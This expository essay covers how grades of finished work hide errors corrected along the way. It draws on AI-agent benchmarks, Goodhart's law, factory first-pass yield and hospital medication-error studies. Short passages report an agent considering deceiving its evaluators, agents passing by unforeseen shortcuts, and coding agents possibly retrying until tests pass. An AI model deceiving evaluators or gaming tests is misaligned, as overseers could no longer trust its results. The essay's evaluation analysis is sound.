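# Final-quality grades and Goodhart's law: how errors made and corrected during AI-assisted work go unmeasured

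## What a grade of the finished product measures

Most work done with the help of artificial intelligence (AI) is graded at the end. A client grades the finished report, or automated tests run on the finished program, and people treat the result as a measure of the quality of the work as a whole. The grade can be accurate about the product and still leave out much of what happened during the work, including errors that people and machines made and corrected before delivery.

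Two hypothetical teams each use an AI system to write 1,000 market reports. The client checks every report and finds ten faulty ones from each team, so both teams get the same grade. But before delivery, Team A's reviewer had corrected errors in 390 drafts, while Team B's reviewer had corrected errors in ten. The teams are equally good for the client, who only wants reports, but they are very different for a manager wondering whether the AI system needs less supervision, and the client's grade doesn't show that difference.

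The deliverable is the finished product that a team or system hands over, such as a paper, a patch to a program, a reply to a customer or a changed record in a database. A final-quality grade is any score that a grader computes from the deliverable alone. The grader may be a person, a program or another AI model. Two identical deliverables must therefore get the same final-quality grade, whatever happened before delivery, unless the grader is inconsistent. Graders often use a scoring guide, called a rubric. A rubric is coarse if it has so few levels or criteria that products of different quality get the same score.

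The process record is whatever shows how someone made the deliverable, such as logs, drafts, edits and reviewers' notes. An AI agent is a system that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a web browser. Its fullest process record is the trajectory, a step-by-step record of one run that includes messages, tool calls and their results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should study these records systematically. It defines logs broadly enough to include the agent's instructions and the grader's rubric and decision, since graders make mistakes too.

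### What the grade leaves out

An intercepted error is one that is found and removed before delivery, whether by a person, a test, another model or the system that made it. In *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI agents eleven professional projects, divided into 150 subtasks, and scored both the submission after each subtask and the final package. On a forensic accounting project, the agent built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 scored 0 on the second subtask because it had not submitted a required workbook of reconciled transactions. During the third subtask, it detected the gap and rebuilt the 3,327-row workbook so that later analysis could refer to it. Its final package scored 84.1 out of 100, the highest of the seven. Nobody could infer from that score that the workbook had been missing, but Liu and colleagues know because they kept every intermediate submission.

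A latent failure occurs when someone skips a required check but the outcome is right anyway, so there is no error to find. Suppose Team A's procedure tells the writer to compare every figure with its source. If the writer skips this step for one report and the figures happen to be correct, that report is as good as one that was checked. Some papers on AI agents call this a "near miss", which can be confusing because in medicine the term means an intercepted error. Kirgis and colleagues describe a related and more worrying case, in which an agent considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly. Its answer is the same as that of an agent that never considered deceiving them.

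A residual error is still in the deliverable, so a grader could in principle find it, but whether it lowers the grade depends on the rubric. In a due-diligence project in *DeliverBench*, the agent built on the model GLM 5.2 received a correction to a payment, from 4,841.5 to 4,249.2 in units of 10,000 yuan. It entered the correct amount in the workbook's change note but left the old amount in the spending schedule, where the calculation still used it. The workbook would pass if the grader checked only whether it acknowledged the correction, but not if the grader opened the schedule.

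More detailed rubrics help here, up to a point. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, take from educational research the distinction between analytic rubrics, which score criteria one at a time, and holistic rubrics, which call for a single overall judgment and are faster to apply but less informative. A long list of criteria can still hide a serious fault. With forty equally weighted criteria, a report that fails one essential requirement and meets the other 39 scores 97.5 out of 100. Weights can make this worse. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics put more of the score on the less essential criteria. A language model simulated the panel of experts who judged what was essential, so the exact count deserves some caution, but the problem is plausible.

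Even with an excellent, detailed rubric, a grader cannot detect the other two cases, intercepted errors and latent failures, unless the deliverable carries traces of how it was made, such as tracked changes. A workbook looks the same whether the agent built it on time or one subtask late, and a correct figure looks the same whether or not anyone checked it.

### One number, two unknowns

The draft error rate is the share of tasks in which an error occurs before any correction. The catch rate is the share of those errors that someone or something intercepts. If each task has at most one error, and if reviewers introduce no new ones, then

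residual error rate = draft error rate × (1 − catch rate).

The two teams look like this, with invented figures chosen to make the arithmetic easy:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Drafts with an error | 400 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 390 | 10 |
| Errors delivered | 10 | 10 |
| Draft error rate | 40% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 97.5% | 50% |
| Residual error rate | 1% | 1% |
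| Residual error rate with no reviewer | 40% | 2% |
| Residual error rate if the catch rate falls by five points | 3% | 1.1% |
| Residual error rate if the draft error rate rises by five points | 1.125% | 3.5% |

Without its reviewer, Team A would deliver 400 faulty reports and Team B would deliver 20. The catch rate can also fall by less, as when reviewers get tired or their managers give them less time. The residual error rate then rises by the size of the fall multiplied by the draft error rate. A fall of five percentage points adds 2 points for Team A but only 0.1 for Team B.

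Team A has the better reviewer, so it isn't simply the worse team. Suppose the client starts ordering harder reports, and the draft error rate rises by five points for both teams. Team A's reviewer catches nearly all the new errors, so its residual rate rises by an eighth of a point. Team B's reviewer catches half, so its residual rate rises by 2.5 points. A manager would want to know whether a team depends on its reviewer, as Team A does, or on the quality of its drafts, as Team B does, before changing anything.

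On the same figures, if each team's reviewer skips 100 drafts at random, about 40 of the skipped drafts will contain an error for Team A and about 2 for Team B. The better the drafts, the less often a skipped check lets an error through, and the less the client's grade changes when checking lapses. A good final grade is therefore poor evidence of careful checking when most drafts are already right.

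The formula simplifies real cases. A single report can contain several errors, in which case counts of errors have to replace shares of tasks. The two rates may also influence each other. A reviewer who finds errors in two drafts out of five probably reads more attentively than one who finds them in one out of a hundred, which might be part of why Team B's reviewer misses half the errors.

With or without these complications, the main difficulty is that the client observes one number and the formula has two unknowns. A residual error rate of 1% could result from a draft error rate of 1% with no checking, a draft error rate of 10% with a catch rate of 90%, or errors in every draft with a catch rate of 99%. The client can conclude only that the draft error rate was at least 1%. Grading another 10,000 reports would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not narrow the range of explanations.

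The explanations call for different remedies, so someone who knows only the residual error rate has to guess whether to work on the drafts or on the checks. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models handle long tasks, argues that metrics based only on outcomes often don't show what went wrong. One of its examples is drawing more answers from a model, which can reduce random variation but doesn't remove a systematic error that all the answers share.

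Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Effectiveness Of Defect Prevention In I.T. For Product Development* (2010) defines *defect removal efficiency*, a catch rate, as the number of defects removed during development divided by the sum of those defects and the ones found late. The denominator is uncertain because nobody has yet found all the remaining defects. *Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) recommends estimating how many remain by capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals.

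The simplest form of this estimate of remaining defects needs two inspectors who work independently. Say the first finds 30 defects and the second finds 20, of which 15 are the same. The second inspector found half of the first's defects, so she probably finds about half of all defects, and her 20 suggest a total of about 40. Together they have found 35, which leaves about five. The estimate is too low if both inspectors tend to notice the same easy defects. It also requires a process record of who found what.

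### Why people grade the product anyway

*FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, August 2026) is a careful example of a final-quality grade. It contains 20 tasks from 20 financial occupations, such as writing a fund's quarterly report. Each task has a rubric of 38 to 49 criteria, with a median of 43. To write the criteria, the researchers had a language model extract professional standards from 1,723 documents that practitioners had produced, and they added penalties for catastrophic failures.

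The main comparison excluded criteria drawn from the human document being graded, because that document would have been graded against itself. It instead used a rubric for the occupation, drawn from other documents of the same type. Four AI models from different families then judged three times whether each criterion was met. Documents by human professionals averaged 73.7 out of 100, and those by three AI agents averaged between 69.6 and 70.3. The confidence intervals overlap, so with 20 tasks the order of the four averages could be due to chance.

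This rubric is detailed, but it grades only the finished document. The human documents are published professional work, which colleagues and compliance staff had presumably reviewed first. The scores, 73.7 for the human documents and 70.3 for the agents', do not account for how much those reviewers corrected or how often an agent reworked its own draft.

The most obvious advantage of grading the finished product is that it takes far less effort than reading trajectories, which can run to millions of words or word fragments. Wang and colleagues estimate that reusing 60 to 70% of the criteria across tasks in the same occupation cut the time needed to prepare a rubric from about four hours to 35 minutes, and marking is then automatic. Grading the product also makes it easier to compare a human analyst with an AI agent. Their process records are very different, and the analyst may leave none,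 but both produce a document that can be graded against the same criteria.

Final grades also don't depend on the method used, which is often an advantage, because a worker who finds a better way to produce a good report should not lose marks for it. And good intermediate work doesn't guarantee a good final product. In *DeliverBench*, all seven agents scored 11.3 to 18.5 points lower on the final package than on their average subtask, partly because corrections in one file had not reached the others. Grading only the intermediate submissions would have overestimated the quality of the final package.

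Kirgis and colleagues concede that grading outcomes is "simple, scalable, and appears objective". They also consider the objection that "a win is a win", because an agent that succeeds by an unforeseen shortcut has still shown capability. They answer that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave in practice, and that an agent that succeeded once may fail after a small change in its tools or surroundings. The objection seems right for the client with 1,000 reports in hand, since those reports are good or bad regardless of how they were produced. It is less convincing when someone uses the grade to predict the quality of the next 1,000 reports under a different reviewer, and most people who read benchmark scores are making a prediction of some kind.

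### Goodhart's law

When people complain about grades and targets, they often cite Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In July 1975 Goodhart gave a paper on British monetary management at a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia in Sydney. Central banks had recently begun to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. There are several ways to measure the money supply, and each country tended to pick the one whose relationship with national income had been most stable so far. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down.

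The oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 could explain some of this. But Goodhart writes in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. This led him to remark that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. He calls this "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

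The best-known wording of Goodhart's law came later, in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more universities expect every student to get one, the less it distinguishes between students.

Goodhart gives two reasons why the law so often holds. The familiar one is that the people being controlled change their behaviour to meet the target. The other is that the authorities want to report success, so they may change their own behaviour or ignore manipulation of the figures that they notice.

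Neither reason applies to the client's grade of the two teams. The grade was entirely accurate about the reports, but it did not reflect the corrections and would have been the same with ten of them or 390. This was true from the first day, and it would have remained true even if nobody had ever based a decision on the grade.

Goodhart's law concerns a measure that stops tracking what it used to track because people act on it. Suppose the client reads only the summary tables before grading a report. At first the grade reflects the quality of the whole report fairly well, because writers who are careful with the tables are careful with everything else. Then Team A's manager ties bonuses to the client's grade. The writers move their effort to the tables, the grade goes up, and the rest of the report gets worse.

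The two problems often occur together because people tend to put less effort into whatever a grade doesn't measure, and later writers have sorted the ways this happens into several variants. But the two problems need different treatment. An extra measurement is a weak defence against Goodhart's law, because it can become a target too. When a grade simply misses something, an extra measurement may be enough. Many factories already use one called first-pass yield, which is the share of units that come out right without rework.

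## Factories: final yield and first-pass yield

Factories usually grade final quality by final yield, the number of good units that come out of a process divided by the number that went in. Manufacturers often repair, or rework, faulty units instead of discarding them, mainly because it is cheaper (*Joint optimization for production operations considering reworking*, 2024). A reworked unit that passes the last inspection counts the same toward final yield as one that was right from the start.

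First-pass yield leaves reworked units out. Engineers usually calculate it for each step of a process and then multiply the results to get the rolled throughput yield, a formula found in lecture notes from Florida International University (2012):

final yield = good units leaving the last step ÷ units entering the first step

first-pass yield of a step = units leaving the step good without rework ÷ units entering the step

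rolled throughput yield = first-pass yield of step 1 × first-pass yield of step 2 × … × first-pass yield of the last step

Suppose 100 units enter a process with four steps, and the factory scraps any unit it can't repair.

| Step | Units in | Scrapped | Good units out | Reworked units among the good | First-pass yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 90 | 5 | 85/100 = 0.850 |
| B | 90 | 10 | 80 | 0 | 80/90 = 0.889 |
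| C | 80 | 5 | 75 | 10 | 65/80 = 0.8125 |
| D | 75 | 5 | 70 | 8 | 62/75 = 0.827 |

Final yield is 70%, since 70 of the 100 units come out good. Rolled throughput yield is 0.850 × 0.889 × 0.8125 × 0.827, or about 51%. This is an estimate of the chance that a unit gets through all four steps without repair or scrapping. If the factory learned to repair the 30 scrapped units as well, and the first-pass yields stayed the same, final yield would rise to 100% but rolled throughput yield would still be about 51%.

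The step figures also show that step C has the lowest first-pass yield of the four. Of the 80 units that enter it, 75 come out good, but ten of those needed rework. C also has the least scrap, and a manager who looked only at scrap would probably try to fix step B first, where nobody reworks anything.

### The hidden factory

The American quality expert Armand Feigenbaum called the part of a company that does this kind of work a "hidden factory". In Walsh's *How to find and fix hidden factories*, the MIT lecturer John Carrier traces the phrase to a General Electric plant in the early 1960s, where Feigenbaum saw that about 30% of the activity was unplanned and did nothing for the customer. The term covers rework as well as all the workarounds that people invent when a process goes wrong and that gradually become normal practice.

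In IndustryWeek's *Dr. Armand Feigenbaum on the Cost of Quality and the Hidden Factory* (1994), Feigenbaum described the hidden factory as "that part of your organization that exists to do bad work". He blamed the process rather than the workers. He estimated that the hidden factory took up 20 to 40% of total capacity in many American companies. He cited no survey for this estimate, and his own firm worked on quality, so the estimate is better evidence that the problem was common than of its exact size.

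Feigenbaum argued that companies overlooked so much work because traditional cost accounting does not separate the cost of getting a product right from the cost of failing to. The wages of someone who repairs circuit boards look the same in the accounts as the wages of someone who assembles them. He also thought that 10 or 15 years of automation had, if anything, made the hidden factory bigger, because companies had often automated wasteful work instead of eliminating it.

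Other records can reveal the work left out of the accounts. Carrier looks for missing time, which doesn't require inspecting a finished product. He checks how often orders arrive late, which jobs the schedulers keep moving, and whether the maintenance logs show a growing backlog.

### Retesting until a unit passes

A failed unit can also count as good without any repair if it passes a second test. Embedded Artistry's *Crash Course on Manufacturing Yield*, a guide for companies that hire contract manufacturers to build electronics, warns that these contractors usually retest and repair units until they pass. The contractors can then report a yield of 100%, and the customer doesn't find out how many units needed a second test or a repair.

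In the guide's example, 21 of 30 circuit boards pass the first test and four more pass on a second try. The other five go to repair, which fixes three. The overall yield is 28 out of 30, or 93%, but only 70% of the boards passed the first test. A contractor that kept working on the last two boards until they passed could truthfully report 100%.

This practice is better documented in the drug industry. *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reports that inspectors have found firms that repeat a test until it passes, then disregard the failures without scientific justification. The guidance calls this "testing into compliance" and describes it as unscientific. Under the guidance, firms should set the maximum number of retests in advance and report every result, including failures.

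Suppose a faulty board has a one-in-five chance of passing a test on each attempt, independently of the other attempts. Its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, with up to five attempts, and about 89% with up to ten. A test that would stop most faulty boards on one attempt lets most of them through when retries are allowed, and final yield goes up. Something similar could happen with coding agents that retry until a program's tests pass.

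Still, there are good reasons to retest. *On-Chip Test Infrastructure Design for Optimal Multi-Site Testing of System Chips* (2007) reports that many companies retest chips that failed only the contact test, which checks whether the chip's terminals connect properly to the test equipment. A poor connection may have nothing to do with the chip. The FDA also accepts retesting to investigate a faulty instrument or a suspected dilution error.

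One of its examples is a drug that must measure between 90 and 110% in an assay. The first result is 89.5%, but seven retests give between 98.8 and 99.1%, and a thorough investigation finds nothing wrong with the batch. The firm might reasonably conclude that the first result was misleading and release the drug. In another example, the first result is 89% and the retests give 90 and 91%. The average of 90% would pass, but the retests tend to confirm that the drug is weak. A reader who saw only the word "pass" could not tell these two batches apart.

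### Do reworked units fail sooner?

If reworked units last as long as the others, a factory that ignores rework loses only time and money. But if they fail sooner, the final inspection has missed a weakness in them, and the customer has a reason to care about rework too.

The clearest evidence that repaired products can fail sooner comes from memory chips, which manufacturers repair by replacing defective memory cells with spares built into the chip. In *Redundancy implications for early-life reliability*, Barnett, Grady and colleagues (2002) took 36-megabit and 8-megabit memory chips that worked after testing and any repairs. They put these chips through high voltage and burn-in, which runs chips under harsh conditions to provoke early failures. The probability of failure rose linearly with the number of repairs.

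The repair itself is probably not to blame. Defects on a silicon wafer tend to cluster, so a chip that needed several repairs probably came from a bad patch. Most defects there are severe enough for the first test to catch. But for every 100 of these, by the estimate in Barnett and Singh's *Relating Yield Models to Burn-In Fall-Out in Time* (2003), there are one or two milder ones that pass the test and grow worse later. These are residual errors, and the number of repairs helps to predict them. The model gives a simple formula:

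failure rate after *i* repairs = failure rate with no repairs × (1 + *i*/α)

α measures how evenly the defects are spread, with smaller values meaning more clustering. If α is 2, a chip with two repairs fails at twice the rate of an unrepaired one, and a chip with six repairs at four times the rate. In a worked example, Barnett and Singh calculate rates of 73, 147, 220 and 293 failures per billion hours of use for chips with zero, two, four and six repairs. These rates are predictions, not observed failure rates, though the model had closely matched the previous year's experiment.

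The absolute rates are low, but the record of repairs is still worth money. A burn-in oven can cost nearly $1 million, and a set of boards to hold the chips can cost $200,000. Barnett and Singh propose sorting chips by their number of repairs and giving the heavily repaired ones a longer burn-in. The manufacturer could not do this if it recorded only that the chips passed.

Evidence from ordinary use is harder to find than evidence from burn-in. Kuper, van der Pol and colleagues (1996), in *Relation between yield and reliability of integrated circuits*, found a clear correlation between factory yield and early failures in the field for several high-volume chips. This supports the idea that the same faults cause both, although the study did not compare repaired chips with unrepaired ones. *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover* found that field failures were 10.2% more common in devices made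 in the weeks just after payday, when many workers left, than in devices made in the weeks just before it.

An earlier study shows that factories may not have usable yield records. In *Relationship Between Manufacturing Yields and Field Failure Rates of Electronic Equipment* (1983), Jones and Pearson set out to compare factory yields with failures in service for 18 electronic units on American military aircraft. The Air Force had ample data on failures in service for all 18, but usable yield data existed for only eight, mainly on the F-15 and F-16. For the F-4 and A-10, the yield data were patchy, mostly because the units were already mature products. Manufacturers also kept no records that would let anyone trace a circuit board's test failures to the particular unit that contained it. The first phase of the project only gathered data, so it reported no correlation, and it ended with a recommendation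 to study more units.

Reworking a soldered part can damage it, because the joint is heated again. In *Effects of Multiple Reworks on the Accelerated Thermal Cycling and Shock Performance*, Ma, Xie and Subbarayan (2012) reworked lead-free assemblies up to five times and then repeatedly heated and cooled them. Multiple reworks shortened the assemblies' characteristic life, a standard measure of how long such parts last, by up to 50%.

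But rework doesn't always make a joint worse. Nie, Osterman and Pecht (2010), in *Microstructural Analysis of Reworked Ball Grid Array Assemblies Under Thermomechanical Loading Conditions*, measured how many cycles between −55 and 125°C it took for 0.1% of assemblies to fail. For lead-free joints, one rework reduced this number by 18%, and three reduced it to almost nothing. For joints that combined lead-free and leaded solder, one rework roughly tripled it, apparently by spreading the lead more evenly. After three reworks, it was still 35% higher than with no rework.

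Whether a reworked unit is as good as one that passed the first time depends on the product, the fault and the repair. A manufacturer can find out only by recording which units it reworked and tracking them afterwards.

### Where first-pass yield can mislead

Multiplying the step yields gives the true share of units that needed no rework only if a unit's chance of passing each step doesn't depend on its history. In the four-step example, if the 23 repairs were all on different units and all those units survived to the end, 47 of the 70 good units had never needed rework. If the same units kept needing repair, and some of them were later scrapped, the number could be as high as 62. The step totals are consistent with any number in this range, and the 51% estimate assumes independence. When faults cluster, as they do on silicon wafers, the estimate will usually be too low. A serial number on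 each unit would let the factory count the units that needed no rework directly.

An example from Quality Digest shows the same difficulty within a single step. Two production lines make units with ten important features each, and both produce five defects per 100 features. One line has a yield of 50% and the other 90%, as would happen if the defects fell on five units out of ten on the first line and all on one unit on the second. Multiplying the pass rates of the features, 0.95¹⁰, gives about 60% for both lines, which is wrong for both. The matching estimates are still a correct sign that the lines will spend about the same on repairs if each defect costs the same to fix.

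First-pass yield also depends on what people count as a defect and as rework. Jones and Pearson count only units that pass on the first trial, which would give 70% for the 30 circuit boards. Embedded Artistry also counts boards that pass on a retest without going to repair, and gets 83%. A stricter tolerance would lower both figures even if the boards were the same, and a worker who fixes a part without recording it raises them.

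The same is true of an inspector who misses faults, because first-pass yield reflects only the faults that someone noticed. In the earlier example of two teams writing 1,000 reports each, Team A's reviewer corrected 390 drafts and Team B's corrected ten, so their first-pass yields are 61% and 99%. The client then found ten more faulty reports from each team. Team A corrected 39% of its drafts and delivered another 1% with faults, so its draft error rate is 40% and its catch rate is 39/40, or 97.5%. First-pass yield and the client's grade together therefore give both unknowns in the residual-error formula, if the client finds every remaining fault. Without the client's count, first-pass yield would be easy to misread, since a team that stopped reviewing its drafts would score 100%.

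## Hospitals: medication errors caught before they reach the patient

The hospital equivalent of final yield is what happens to the patient. Pharmacists and nurses usually handle a drug between the doctor's order and the patient, and they correct many errors, so few patients may come to harm from their drugs even if the doctors prescribe carelessly.

Ranchon, Salles and colleagues (2011), in *Chemotherapeutic errors in hospitalised cancer patients*, recorded the medication errors that staff found during a year of chemotherapy at a French university hospital. Doctors wrote prescriptions by hand, and pharmacists checked each one against the patient's details and the planned treatment. Technicians double-checked every step of the preparation, and pharmacists inspected the result before sending it to the ward. Of 6,607 prescriptions, 341 (5.2%) had at least one error, and staff intercepted 329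 of these before they reached patients. The remaining errors meant that two patients needed closer monitoring, but no patient was harmed. Counting only harmed patients would have given zero, the same result as a year with no errors.

### What the intercepted errors would have done

The hospital's pharmacists judged that the errors in 191 of the 329 intercepted prescriptions would have had no effect on the patient. Two physicians in the relevant specialty then independently assessed each of the other 138, using the patient's history and a worksheet based on published cases of similar errors. Of the 329 prescriptions, 81.4% would have done no harm, 13.4% would have caused temporary injury, 2.6% would have caused permanent injury and 2.6% would have put the patient's life in danger. Ranchon and colleagues estimated that four to eight patients would have died and that the errors would have led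 to 216 extra days in hospital.

One of these errors was a prescription for 592.5 mg of the drug vinblastine instead of 9.48 mg, more than 60 times the intended dose. Several other prescriptions were for ten times the intended dose, such as 415 mg of doxorubicin instead of 41.5 mg, which looks like a lost decimal point. In another case, staff on the ward stopped vincristine just before it was injected into the spinal fluid instead of a vein.

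The estimate of four to eight deaths is a judgment about events that didn't happen. The two physicians agreed fairly well on blood cancers (kappa 0.75) but less well on lung cancers (kappa 0.42). A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The estimate also assumes that nobody after the pharmacist would have caught the errors. A technician might well have questioned a 60-fold overdose that the pharmacist missed, so the estimate probably overstates the effect of removing only the pharmacist's check.

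Doctors might also prescribe more carefully if they knew that nobody would check. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023), a review of research on wrong-patient orders, mentions a clinician who relied on the pharmacist to catch mistakes in hurried orders. If many doctors do this, the error rate in draft orders is partly a result of the checking, and adding the intercepted errors to those that reached patients is not enough to work out what would happen without the pharmacist.

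A count of intercepted errors also doesn't measure how dangerous they were. Of the 449 individual errors in the French study, 196 were missing information, such as the patient's weight or the prescriber's signature, and only 11 were overdoses of more than twice the intended amount. Halving the number of incomplete forms would have cut the hospital's error count by more than a fifth without making a dangerous overdose any less likely.

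In an Italian study, staff intercepted only 68% of prescribing errors, compared with 97% in the French study, but no patient suffered major harm in either. Aita, Belvedere and colleagues (2013), in *Chemotherapy prescribing errors*, examined 835 electronic prescriptions for cancer outpatients in Udine and found errors in 167, or 20%. In 103 of these, the error came from a faulty template in the prescribing software, typically one that left out how to give the drug. Without the template errors, the rate was 8%. Aita and colleagues judged that six of the 181 errors could have caused major or catastrophic injury.

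Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers counted. The French figures include only errors that somebody noticed during routine work or reported, whereas the Italian reviewers went back through the records looking for errors. The French total leaves out any error that everyone missed, so the true catch rate there could be lower than 97%. Software engineers have the same difficulty with defect removal efficiency.

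### Finding corrections in the order log

Few hospitals can spare people to write down every correction, but most now have a computer log of the orders that clinicians place and cancel. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, used such a log to find orders that clinicians had placed for the wrong patient. Their measure, called retract-and-reorder, uses software to look for this sequence:

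1. A clinician places an order for one patient.
2. The same clinician cancels it within ten minutes.
3. Within the next ten minutes, the same clinician places the order for a different patient.

Suppose a doctor is about to order an antibiotic for Mr Jones when a nurse asks her about Ms Smith. The doctor opens Ms Smith's record to answer, forgets to switch back and orders the antibiotic in it. A minute later she notices the name, cancels the order and enters it for Mr Jones. Both patients get the right treatment, and the only trace of the error is in the order log.

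The sequence can also occur by coincidence, as when a clinician cancels a duplicate order for one patient and then orders the same drug for another. The researchers asked the clinicians about the flagged events, and they confirmed 170 of 223 as wrong-patient orders, a positive predictive value of 76.2%. Using the measure, the researchers estimated that clinicians at four hospitals had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. An earlier estimate from voluntary reports was about nine per hospital per year, according to Adelman (2022), in *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures to Capture Violations*.

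Adelman's team later repeated the validation in a different hospital system with different software, and the positive predictive value was almost the same, at 76.7%. The team also tried extending the cancellation window from ten minutes to 30. This added 84 events to the original 245, but only 24 of the added events were errors, and the positive predictive value fell to 64.4%. The longer a clinician waits before cancelling, the more likely the change has a cause other than a mistake.

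The same idea works for other kinds of errors. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build measures of wrong doses, routes or frequencies from orders that a clinician cancels and re-enters for the same patient with one detail changed. The method starts with a window of 30 minutes to cancel and ten to reorder, then adjusts it according to the results. In one year at the hospitals studied, clinicians placed 21.4 million orders and cancelled about 386,000 of them within 30 minutes. About 11,500 of the cancelled orders fitted the wrong-patient pattern, and more than 100,000 fitted the pattern of a changed detail.

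To validate a new measure, Spector and colleagues run the search every 30 minutes and telephone the clinician within six hours. The interviewer asks open questions, without suggesting that the clinician made a mistake. Two other clinicians independently classify the event, counting it as a false alarm if they are unsure. Adelman reports a positive predictive value of 76.7% for wrong-dose orders and 87.3% for wrong-frequency orders. These figures might not hold for a night shift, because the interviewers worked only on weekdays during business hours. Some clinicians may also have been reluctant to admit an error.

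In the interviews, which asked about specific errors soon after they happened, interruptions accounted for 80.6% of wrong-patient orders and clicking on an adjacent name for only 10.6%. Focus groups and surveys had suggested that clinicians often clicked on the name next to the one they wanted.

### Using caught errors to test prevention

Adelman and colleagues used retract-and-reorder as the outcome of a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and about 900,000 ordering sessions. One group saw an alert to verify the patient's identity, another had to re-enter the patient's identification, and a control group did neither. Compared with the control group, the alert reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% and re-entry by 40%.

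A larger trial tested the advice that clinicians should have only one patient's record open at a time. In *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019), 3,356 clinicians placed 12.1 million orders, some with a limit of one record and others with a limit of four. The rate of wrong-patient orders per 100,000 ordering sessions was 90.7 with the one-record limit and 88.0 with the four-record limit, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians who could open four records completed two-thirds of their sessions with only one open, so the trial was a weaker test than its size suggests. But several other studies also found no benefit, and *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (2026) reports that the US safety guide has dropped the advice. Some clinicians had also used a colleague's login to get around the restriction.

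Harm from wrong-patient orders is so rare that either trial would have been very hard to run with patient harm as the outcome. Spector and colleagues note that intercepted errors occur up to 100 times as often as errors that reach the patient. They argue that both kinds have the same causes, so an intervention that reduces one should reduce the other.

The main limitation, which Spector and colleagues acknowledge, is that retract-and-reorder does not count errors that reach the patient. A clinician who never notices a mistake never cancels the order. The positive predictive value doesn't help here, because it is the share of flagged events that are errors, not the share of errors that the software flags. The number of real errors in the count is roughly

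errors counted = errors made × share that the clinician corrects within the time window.

Suppose clinicians place 1,000 orders for the wrong patient and correct 800 of them in time. The hospital then changes its software, and the number of corrected orders falls to 600. Clinicians may now make 750 errors and still correct 80% of them, which leaves 150 uncorrected instead of 200. Or they may still make 1,000 errors but correct only 60%, which leaves 400. The number of corrected orders alone therefore can't show whether the new software made patients safer or less safe.

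Galanter, Bryson and colleagues (2014), in *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors during Computerized Entry*, studied alerts that asked prescribers what condition a drug was for. They found that 176 of 127,458 alerts intercepted a mix-up between similar drug names, such as metoprolol and metoclopramide. They similarly warn that a hurried prescriber is more likely to choose the wrong drug and less likely to notice the mistake after an alert. In a busy period, the number of intercepted errors could therefore stay level or fall while more errors got through.

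This seems a minor problem for the trial of ID re-entry. There is no obvious reason why re-entering a patient's ID would make clinicians worse at noticing mistakes afterwards, so most of the 40% reduction is probably real. The problem is greater for interventions that affect attention, such as a change in workload. Researchers can avoid it by planting errors themselves, as a later experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients did, because they then know how many errors there were to find.

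I am also less sure than Spector and colleagues that intercepted errors have the same causes as the others.

 

Adelman found that 97% of wrong-patient orders were slips or lapses, and clinicians caught 93% of them unaided. Most errors of dose, route and frequency were faulty decisions, such as failing to adjust a dose for the patient's weight, and pharmacists or other colleagues caught a substantial share. Because a doctor who doesn't know the right dose has no reason to cancel the wrong one, errors that come from ignorance are probably more common among those that reach patients than among those in the log.

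### Voluntary error reports

Many hospitals rely mainly on staff to report errors. The number of reports depends on how many errors occur, how many the staff notice, and how many they report. A rise in reports can mean that care has become more dangerous or that staff are noticing or reporting more of the errors.

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2015), in *What are incident reports telling us?*, measured how many prescribing errors were made, detected and reported at two teaching hospitals in Sydney. They checked 3,291 patient records and found 12,567 errors, of which 539 were likely to harm the patient. According to the records, staff had detected 118 of the 539 (21.9%). They had reported seven. Staff may have noticed others without writing anything down, as Macquarie University's *Study medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety* points out. Staff therefore reported about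 6% of the serious errors they were recorded as detecting. If they had reported 12%, the number of reports would have doubled with no change in prescribing.

Researchers checked the records of two hospitals and found that the one with more incident reports had the lower error rate. Ranking hospitals by their number of reports can therefore put them in the wrong order, though two hospitals are too few to show that more reports generally mean safer care.

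A later study at two Australian children's hospitals, *Paediatric medication incident reporting* (Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, 2024), found much the same. It identified 11,302 prescribing errors, of which staff had reported 36. Forty of the errors were associated with actual harm to a child, but staff had detected only seven of these and reported four. Even when an error affects the final outcome, a hospital may not recognise that the harm resulted from an error.

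*Enhancing Interprofessional Team Performance to Prevent Medication Errors in Emergency Care* (Chu, Phutrakool and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to interpret a change in the number of reported errors. Chu and colleagues trained 60 doctors, nurses and pharmacists at a Thai emergency department in teamwork, expecting medication errors to fall. Staff reported 113 intercepted prescribing errors (0.8% of visits) in the three months before the training and 151 (1.1%) in a three-month period afterwards. Chu and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign of better detection and a more open culture.

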